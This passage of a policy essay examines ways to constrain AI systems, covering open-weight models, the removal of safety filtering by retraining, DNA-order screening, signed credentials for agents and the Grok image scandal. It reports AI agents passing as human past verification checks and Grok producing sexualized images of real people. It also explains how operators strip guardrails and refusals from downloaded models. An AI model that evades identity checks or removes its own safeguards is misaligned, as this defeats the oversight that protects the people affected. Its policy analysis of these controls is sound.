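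Anthropic never had to give up its restrictions, but they didn't bind the Pentagon, which found other suppliers. On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their models on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Miami Herald reports that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

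The same report describes technical problems with Claude's replacements, and intelligence analysts still depended on Claude in May. Even after calling Claude a security risk, the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove it. A supplier's restrictions therefore have some force for as long as the customer can't replace the product, which for the Pentagon was a matter of months. Anthropic might have kept more influence if the other leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, but each stood to gain a contract by not doing so.

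The Pentagon would probably object to an outside guardrail even more strongly than it objected to Anthropic's terms. Those terms were only contractual, and on a classified network Anthropic might never have learned of a violation. A safety model that enforced the same limits could block a command during an operation. After the September ruling, the Pentagon would have a good chance of excluding the supplier of such a model, especially a foreign one such as LawZero. Congress has a stronger position than any supplier because it could write the limits into law, so "any lawful use" would no longer include the prohibited uses.

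## What can constrain a model whose weights anyone can download?

When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic, which controlled every copy. No such letter could withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights on November 4. The model has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter it would fit on three eight-chip servers, and anyone with that hardware can download and run it.

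Suppose the billing firm builds its agent on this model. A safety model works only if the firm's software sends it each command and waits for an answer, so the firm can leave the safety model out, even if Moonshot supplied one with the weights. People can also remove the refusals a developer has trained into a model. The firm could retrain Kimi for purposes Moonshot never intended, and Moonshot couldn't make the firm give back its copy.

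Britain's AI Security Institute tests both open and hosted models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists abilities a developer permanently loses by releasing weights, including detecting misuse, improving safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model. When Fable's safeguards failed, Anthropic could add a new classifier for every user. Moonshot could publish a corrected Kimi, but people could keep using the old one.

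A careful firm can still add a guardrail voluntarily. UK AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open models, and the billing firm could run both Kimi and Scientist AI on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else.

### How far behind are open models?

A rule that covers only hosted models does reach the most capable AI, because the most capable models are still hosted. How much protection this gives depends on how soon an open model can do the same things.

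Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail hosted ones. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale, and looked up when a publicly available hosted model had first reached each open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

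The gap looks longer for hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index of cyber skills built by the research group Epoch AI. In mid-October, the best open model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available then, so the gap may have narrowed since.

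In July, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind hosted ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Its testers used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months before it. On the 20-hour network, where an agent has to carry out a long plan, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

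The choice of tests also affects estimates of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months on Epoch AI's general index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

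| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
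| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

If a law required a guardrail on every hosted model that could break into a small company's network, attackers could avoid it by waiting six or seven months, by Epoch AI's estimate, for an open model with the same skill. The law would still work against people who kept using hosted models, and against misuse of newer hosted models that open ones hadn't yet matched. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and by then open models would have matched today's hosted ones for almost a year.

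The same problem affects limits on who may use a model, such as the restrictions on Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one. Within five months of Mythos's release, anyone could download a model that did about as well on those tests.

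### Removing knowledge before release

A developer that can't control how people use its model can still control what the model learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They made a list of terms common in texts about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. In a less strict version, a classifier checked some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

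The filtered models knew much less about that biology and did as well as before on other subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of defence had withstood.

That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used to train the models originally. The estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable collection of texts and knows how to retrain a model, which some attackers would find harder to acquire than the money.

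An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance in a search result. An agent with web access might therefore find the information its developer had removed.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses and had little effect on other proteins. The damage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for the use of filtering on larger ones. But retraining restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter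 per token, retraining that model took less than half a percent of the computing used to train it originally.

The cost of recovery did rise quickly with model size. On one measure, it was about 50 times higher for the largest model than for one a twentieth of its size. If another twentyfold increase in size had the same effect, recovery would cost roughly $4,000, enough to deter a curious student but not a successful extortion gang.

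Filtering is probably less effective against hacking, because the necessary skills overlap with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

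| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that its model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and attackers who wanted more capability could download a model from Moonshot's competitor DeepSeek, which cancelled much of the cuts' safety benefit.

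Data filtering also can't replace a safety model in the billing firm's case. The agent doesn't need the kind of knowledge that developers filter out to copy patient records to the wrong server, and they could hardly remove its ability to copy files.

### Weights that resist retraining

Some researchers try to make the finished weights harder to alter. In one method, circuit breaking, a developer trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal calculations and prevent a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that this complemented filtering, because it made their models less able to use dangerous information from a prompt. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information supplied in the prompt.

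People who invent such defences also tend to overestimate them. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that papers on new defences often claim the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers find that the best last only several hundred. Several hundred steps would cost a few dollars at the price Maiwald and colleagues estimate for 10,000 steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. *TamperBench* tests 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering, which should at least make the claims comparable.

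Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique, in which the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and deletes that part before release. The developer could keep a complete copy on its own servers for trusted users. This would resemble Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos, except that the public version would lack the knowledge instead of relying on a filter. Someone with suitable data might still train the knowledge back into the public version.

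### Testing before the weights are out

Testing a model before release gives its developer a last chance to withhold the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release K3's weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. That was fairly reassuring, but if K3 had scored 80 percent, neither the British nor the American institute could have ordered Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to keep the weights private.

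A reassuring result can also become obsolete. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and the score on Moonshot's own hacking test rose from 33.3 to 81 percent in about three months. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, which it says has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to additional training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Both companies have far more computing power and expertise than most attackers. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, so a tester also has to consider how further training might change the model.

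Some government tests take place after a model's weights are released, when the results can only serve as a warning. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after its release and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the same model refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks.

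Moonshot could wait longer between hosting a model and publishing its weights. The company offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers 12 days before it published the weights. During that period it could have fixed or withdrawn the model if outsiders had found something alarming. Three months would give testers a much better chance of finding such problems, and defenders could use the hosted model in the meantime to find weaknesses in their own systems. Moonshot would have to accept the risk that a rival published comparable weights first.

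### Licenses and repositories

A developer could write a guardrail into the license that comes with its weights. The billing firm's lawyers would probably insist on following it, because an open breach could lead to a lawsuit and might complicate the firm's insurance. But developers of leading open models often choose permissive terms. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, according to noze. That license lets people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice.

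A developer can set stricter terms, but it has trouble enforcing them against people it can't monitor or sue. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military uses, for example. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that this use was unauthorized, but it had no way to switch the tool off.

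Most people get open weights from a repository such as Hugging Face, which could ask users to identify themselves or refuse to host a model that failed a safety test. These measures work best if the repository takes them before the first download. In February 2023, Meta offered the original Llama only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people who already had copies could keep sharing them.

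A repository can still make misuse less convenient by removing models that someone has modified to stop refusing harmful requests. An amateur would then have to find such a model elsewhere or make one. A determined attacker would do so, and other repositories exist, including Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

### Companies that run open models for others

Many users of open models pay a company for API access instead of downloading the weights. The company runs the model on its own servers, so it can check every request, as Anthropic can for Claude, and could use a safety model to do so. Large models make this arrangement more attractive, since few firms want to buy three expensive servers to run one agent.

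Moonshot itself needs such companies. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot couldn't.

It is hard to know how much open-model use a filter at these companies could reach, because use on private machines goes unreported. The share is probably lower for criminal use than for ordinary business use. If 80 percent of all use ran through these companies but only 30 percent of criminal use did, even a perfect filter at every one of them would miss 70 percent of criminal use.

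Competition makes these companies less likely to install a strict filter. Customers of a company that hosts Kimi can get the same weights from another host, whereas customers who leave Claude have to get used to a different model. A host whose safety model produced many false positives would lose customers to hosts without one.

Open models can also be so cheap to run that a guardrail would add a large share to the cost. UK AISI estimates that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a capable guardrail added $1 to each run, the cost would rise by about 1 percent for Opus and 84 percent for DeepSeek. A cheap classifier would be affordable for either model, but a guardrail as capable as the agent, which is what Bengio wants, could easily cost more to run than the agent itself.

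A legal duty on all such companies in a country would remove much of the incentive to undercut one another, but their customers could still use a foreign host or their own machines.

### The dispute over open release

Defenders of open release worry about who would control AI if only a few companies had the weights. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that people with full access to a powerful model have a great advantage over those limited to a restricted service. He argues that licensing would entrench that advantage, and that people who wanted power would try to steal the weights, train their own models or take jobs where they could control them. He would instead regulate high-risk uses, hold people liable for harm and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

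The US administration strengthened this concern in 2026 when it influenced who could use GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos but did not publish its criteria. Nobody can take an open model away from a user that a government or company dislikes. But Howard's alternative requires identifying whoever caused the harm, and an anonymous attacker with a private copy may be hard to find.

Open weights also help independent researchers. UK AISI uses them for some of its safety research, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study them. LawZero might need open weights if no large company lets it fine-tune a frontier model.

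Howard also expects broad access to help defenders, since most people are not criminals and many would use powerful models to find and fix problems. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after a hosted model had refused. But defenders have to repair every important weakness and persuade people to install the repairs, because an attacker may need only one they missed.

Critics of open release mainly object that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that waits can still publish the weights later. That is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, though its strength depends on what else attackers can use. Take a hypothetical model whose open release would bring $50 million a month in benefits but carry a 5 percent chance of attacks costing $10 billion. If a three-month delay let defenders prevent half of that damage, it would cost $150 million and save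 $250 million on average, so it would be worthwhile. But if there were an 80 percent chance that attackers could do the same damage with a rival's open model, the delay would save only $50 million on average. One developer's caution may therefore accomplish little.

Some objections are less specific. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme for developers and now works at OpenAI, as calling a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI earns its money mainly from hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, and Moonshot has one in the opposite argument.

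The two sides also disagree about how much harm open models have already done. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and its weights had been public for more than a month without an obvious disaster. A wave of critical software flaw disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

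The public evidence can't settle this yet. Investigators often don't know which model an attacker used, if any, and a developer has no records of how a private copy is used. One month without a visible disaster is also weak evidence about what people will do with the same weights over several years.

### Using the time before open models catch up

If open models will match today's hosted ones within months, defenders can use those months to prepare. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for people with access to the best hosted systems. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organizations to get ready. According to Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the agencies did so because they no longer believe that anyone can limit AI's hacking abilities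 to people with good intentions.

This strategy is more realistic than most of the alternatives because it doesn't require anybody to control an open model. But the time available to fix an individual flaw can be much shorter than the gap between models. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied Firefox repairs that developers had published in the source code but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to lure people to a malicious website. Even so, software makers now have a strong reason to shorten the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it.

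Some organizations also get more time to prepare than others. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses months before a comparable open model existed. A hospital outside the program had to rely on weaker or more restricted models. The hospital still benefits when a member repairs software it uses, provided it installs the update before attackers find the same flaw.

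## Can the services an AI depends on refuse to deal with it?

Nobody can make the operator of a downloaded model connect it to a guardrail, but the model still needs other people's services to do much outside its own computer. It may have to order materials, log in to a website or pay somebody. The supplier of such a service can use a safety model to judge each request, without access to the AI that sent it, and refuse any that look dangerous. This works only if the dangerous step has to pass through a supplier that checks.

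### DNA made to order

Companies that make DNA to order have checked requests this way for about two decades. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. The companies designed these checks for human customers, so this is only an analogy for constraining AI. But the check works the same way if an AI designed the sequence or placed the order.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field, explains why this is a good control point. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared it with more than 200 other places to intervene, including the sale of ordinary laboratory equipment. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA, whereas a pipette has so many uses that the seller can't infer the buyer's purpose from the purchase. Gene-length DNA is also hard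 to make at home. Only about 200 companies sell it, and about 70 percent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

Screening software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern". If an order matches, the company's staff look into who the customer is and what the order is for, then ship, refuse or report it.

The company often gets this software from another organization. One example, listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source program from IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva. One organization's safety software can therefore already stop orders at companies that didn't help build it, and LawZero hopes to do the same with agents' actions.

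DNA companies faced the same worry about confidentiality that made banks object to Anthropic's data retention. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes Blackwatch, an early program that the company Blue Heron Biotech tested after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Blackwatch compared orders with a database of dangerous sequences without sending the orders to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed private.

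Competition soon put companies under pressure to weaken their checks. In 2009, two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed screening without human review, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said the method was worse than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. Since then, the price of DNA has kept falling, so the fixed cost of screening takes up a larger share of each sale.

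### How many suppliers have to take part?

Estimates of how much screening takes place seem to conflict. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily and hold an estimated 80 percent of the market, according to Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) likewise reports that about 20 percent of orders go unscreened. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify.

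Both can be true because a few large companies fill most of the orders, and some small ones may screen without advertising it. An attacker needs only one willing supplier, so the number of companies matters more than their market share.

Sentinel Bio's staff and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande built a model that follows an attacker who picks a supplier, may be refused and may try again. A simpler version shows how it works. Suppose the attacker picks suppliers at random, and those that screen catch 90 percent of dangerous orders. The chance *s* that any one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × coverage, where coverage is the share of suppliers that screen. If the attacker tries again after a refusal with probability *r*, the chance of eventually succeeding is

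*s* ÷ (1 − (1 − *s*) × *r*).

| Suppliers that screen | Success if *r* = 90% | Success if *r* = 50% | Success if *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |

At 80 percent coverage, the attacker still succeeds four times out of five if a refusal has few consequences. The success rate falls to 30 percent if nine attackers in ten give up or get arrested after a refusal. Sentinel Bio's fuller model also shows that going from 10 to 20 percent coverage achieves almost nothing, while the benefits grow quickly above 50 or 60 percent. IFP aims for more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030.

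These figures assume the attacker doesn't know which suppliers screen. An attacker who can identify one that doesn't screen will succeed on the first attempt, however good the other suppliers' software is. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. But customers who want to buy responsibly need such a list, and public certification would reward companies for screening. A screening law that covers every supplier in a country largely removes this conflict.

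The assumed 90 percent detection rate is probably generous. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organization with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised questions. Nearly all of the 38 providers shipped them, including almost all the consortium members in the test. IFP notes heated debate over the test's methods but says several unpublished studies support its general conclusion. Splitting an order among suppliers can also hide its purpose, as splitting a task among AI models can. Efforts to build a shared clearinghouse for such orders are at an early stage.

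### The US policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that comes close to requiring an outside safety check. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check customers' identities, and keep records for at least eight years. The software must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which should make a refused order riskier for an attacker.

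Under the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one violation can count against a whole university. Its structure would suit AI guardrails quite well. The government tests the safety software, the supplier has to run it, and the buyer has a strong reason to use that supplier.

But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that serve only such buyers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into one that covers every supplier. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, as did leaders of US companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).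 Mandatory screening isn't a bad idea just because the AI companies have an obvious interest in it, but it would reduce the danger from their models at other companies' expense.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, raise much the same problem as open-weight models, because the customer no longer has to send each order to a supplier. The new policy requires these machines to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that the rule covers only new machines. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that NIST won't get enough money for its new duties.

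*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that a proposed EU law, expected to be adopted in 2027, would require screening and allow fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue. Britain has voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms. China has no national requirement, although large Chinese suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

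American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 percent of purchases, so they can extend the rules abroad. IFP mentions a German supplier that started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. A large buyer of AI agents could put similar pressure on foreign deployers, but this wouldn't work on a supplier that sells only to people who dislike the rules.

### Agreeing on what is dangerous

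A screening law also needs an agreed definition of a dangerous order. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) points out that without one, a cautious company may lose legitimate customers, while a permissive one may face penalties if the government later disagrees with its judgment. Companies therefore have a reason to oppose strict enforcement until someone writes a standard.

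Members of an industry working group agreed on whether a sequence was harmless or potentially dangerous in 76.4 percent of the cases they examined. They disagreed about 5.1 percent, and scientists knew too little about the rest. Beal and Alexanian propose marking the uncertain cases and judging companies only on the others, so that no company is punished for a reasonable mistake.

LawZero could use a similar "disputed" category when it tests a guardrail. But agents' commands are harder to classify than DNA. A gene from a dangerous virus is suspicious in almost any DNA order, while the command used to steal the billing firm's records may be identical to the one used to back them up.

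Even the DNA standard won't stay reliable without work. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless the methods' developers update them. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, is paying for better software, but they accept that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped. They increasingly want suppliers to report signs of misuse to the police as well as refuse orders.

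### Signed credentials for AI agents

Websites and payment networks handle far more varied requests than DNA companies do. A shop's website can't inspect the model behind an agent, but it can ask who sent the agent. Web Bot Auth, a scheme backed by the internet company Cloudflare, does this with digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a known address on its own website.
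2. When the agent visits the shop, its software uses the private key to sign a short statement. The statement names the shop's site and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature won't work at another shop or after it has expired.
4. The shop decides whether to let that operator's agents in.

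OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in July 2025, and in October Amazon added Web Bot Auth to its browser tool for agents.

Payment companies have introduced related schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth and lets a merchant recognize agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens to use in place of a card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a signed "mandate" to record what the customer has authorized. If the billing firm's mandate allowed payments of up to $5,000, the payment system could reject the agent's attempt to pay $50,000. This could prevent some expensive accidents without involving a safety model.

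None of these schemes was designed to certify that a safety model checks the agent's actions. Web Bot Auth identifies the operator, and a mandate shows what the customer agreed to. Visa or Mastercard could require a guardrail before approving an agent, but the operator might switch the guardrail off afterwards.

A stronger credential would cover each action. When the billing firm's agent proposed a payment, LawZero's guardrail could assess it and sign the amount, the recipient and the time. Changing the amount after approval would invalidate the signature, and the bank would refuse any agent's payment without a valid one. The firm could still run an agent without the guardrail, but that agent couldn't spend the firm's money.

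Requiring this signature would protect money better than patient records. A reputable storage company could also require it before accepting a file from an agent, but a thief could have the records sent to their own server, which would accept them without it.

### Agents that pass as people

An agent can avoid a credential check by posing as a human visitor. In July 2025, users saw ChatGPT's agent click the box Cloudflare uses to verify that a visitor is human. In November, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

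Whatever the courts decide about Perplexity, a criminal won't sign an agent's requests just because a website's operator asks. If the site treats unsigned visitors as human, the check applies only to agents that identify themselves. If it rejects all unsigned visitors, people have to prove they are human, and an agent's operator might still use a real person's login.

Banks are in a better position because they already have to know who owns an account, even when an agent makes the payment. But the x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets software pay for online services in digital currency without a card or an account with the seller. A safety requirement on Visa and Mastercard would not cover those payments.

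### The response to Grok's images

The dispute over Grok shows what suppliers and governments can do to a company that hasn't asked for a filter. Elon Musk's company xAI both develops Grok and deploys it on the social network X. In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them in revealing clothes, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

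| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | X | Limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK regulator | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| January 14 | X | Announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothes |
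| January 23 | Malaysia | Lifted its block |
| January 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |
| February 1 | Indonesia | Lifted its block on conditions |

The first change left the same abilities available in Grok's separate app and on its website. The second change was more serious but also incomplete. In late January, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok still produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 requests.

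The national blocks came quickly, but people could get around them with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The regulators had more legal power but needed more time, and X had announced both changes before the European Commission opened its investigation.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google on January 9 to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed available, but in April NBC News reported on a letter in which Apple told the senators that it had privately found both apps in violation of its rules. Apple had rejected an update to Grok as inadequate and warned that it might remove the app, then approved a later version after further changes.

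An app store could use the same power to require an outside safety model, since it can reject every update until the developer installs one. But Apple left the choice of safeguards to xAI. Its authority covered only the app, so an iPhone owner could still open Grok's website in a browser. App stores also sometimes miss violations. Also in January, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found about 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress people. The companies removed dozens of them after its report.

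Card companies could have applied pressure too, especially once X had made image generation a paid feature, but neither Visa nor Mastercard publicly stopped processing payments to X. Both had stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after reports of videos showing sexual abuse. Within days, Pornhub removed all videos from unverified users, which were most of its collection.

It is hard to tell which pressure changed Grok, because so many people were complaining at once. Apple's threat is the clearest case of a supplier setting a condition and checking whether the company had met it. But none of these measures stopped people from making similar images with open-weight models.

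### When a refusal has force

A refusal by one major supplier can do a lot to discipline a reckless company but very little to stop a determined criminal, because a large business needs many suppliers to keep working with it and a criminal may need only one, once. xAI would lose customers if Apple removed its app, even if every other store kept it. An extortion gang turned away by three storage companies could send its stolen files to a fourth.

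Of the three cases, DNA screening is the most promising against criminals, because the suppliers control the dangerous step of turning a sequence in a text file into a molecule. A website or an app store controls only one of several ways to do something, so people it refuses can often use another. Few other harms require a step like the one DNA suppliers control. An attacker can steal records or write malicious software entirely on computers they control.

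The supplier also has to recognize the dangerous request. A DNA order specifies the sequence the customer wants, so the company can judge whether the product is dangerous even if the customer lies about being human. A bank sees only the amount and the recipient. It could recognize a payment to a known criminal, but a payment for an ordinary server looks the same whether the buyer plans to run a shop or an unguarded agent.

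### The cost to everyone else

Safety checks can help large companies keep out small ones, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge this risk for DNA suppliers. They suggest that public standards and a competitive market in screening services would help small firms by sparing them from building their own systems. ARI, however, argues that uniform rules would prevent regulatory capture by large firms.

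Free software has already removed much of the cost of screening sequences, but checking customers is more expensive. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance reduced the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the cost of the check would fall from 7–20 percent of the price of one order to less than 2 percent.

Small agent developers can sign requests at almost no cost, but a shop that has never heard of them may still turn their agents away. If websites admit only agents from a few familiar companies, new developers can't build the record they need to become familiar.

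Identity checks also make it harder to use a service anonymously. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that new standards call for suppliers to verify every customer's identity, but require them to investigate a customer's legitimacy only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Such checks seem reasonable for a specialized product that few people buy, but they would be much more intrusive on ordinary websites, where someone might be reading about an illness or contacting a journalist.

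Researchers have proposed cryptographic credentials that prove a visitor is a person without revealing who they are. These would protect privacy better than a passport scan, but people could still lend theirs to an AI agent.

The objection to giving payment and platform companies this power is that they may use it against lawful activities. In July 2025, after a campaign aimed at payment companies, the game store Steam removed some adult games, and its smaller rival itch.io hid its adult games from search. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, but Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited Mastercard's rules. A game developer who wanted to appeal could therefore hardly tell who had made the decision.

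A safety requirement for agents' payments could create the same confusion. If the guardrail wrongly flagged the billing firm's payroll as theft, the bank could blame the card network, and the card network could blame LawZero, while the firm's employees waited for their wages. The firm would need a quick way to get a person to review the payment and another way to pay in the meantime, though a thief could try to use that alternative too.

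## Which company should carry the duty, and who answers for the safety model's mistakes?

A law requiring safety checks would have to settle who pays when a guardrail blocks something harmless or misses something dangerous. It would also have to settle whether the model's developer, the firm that deploys it, or both must make the agent safe. Economic theory suggests that a modest duty on the deployer alone can leave the agent less safe than no duty at all.

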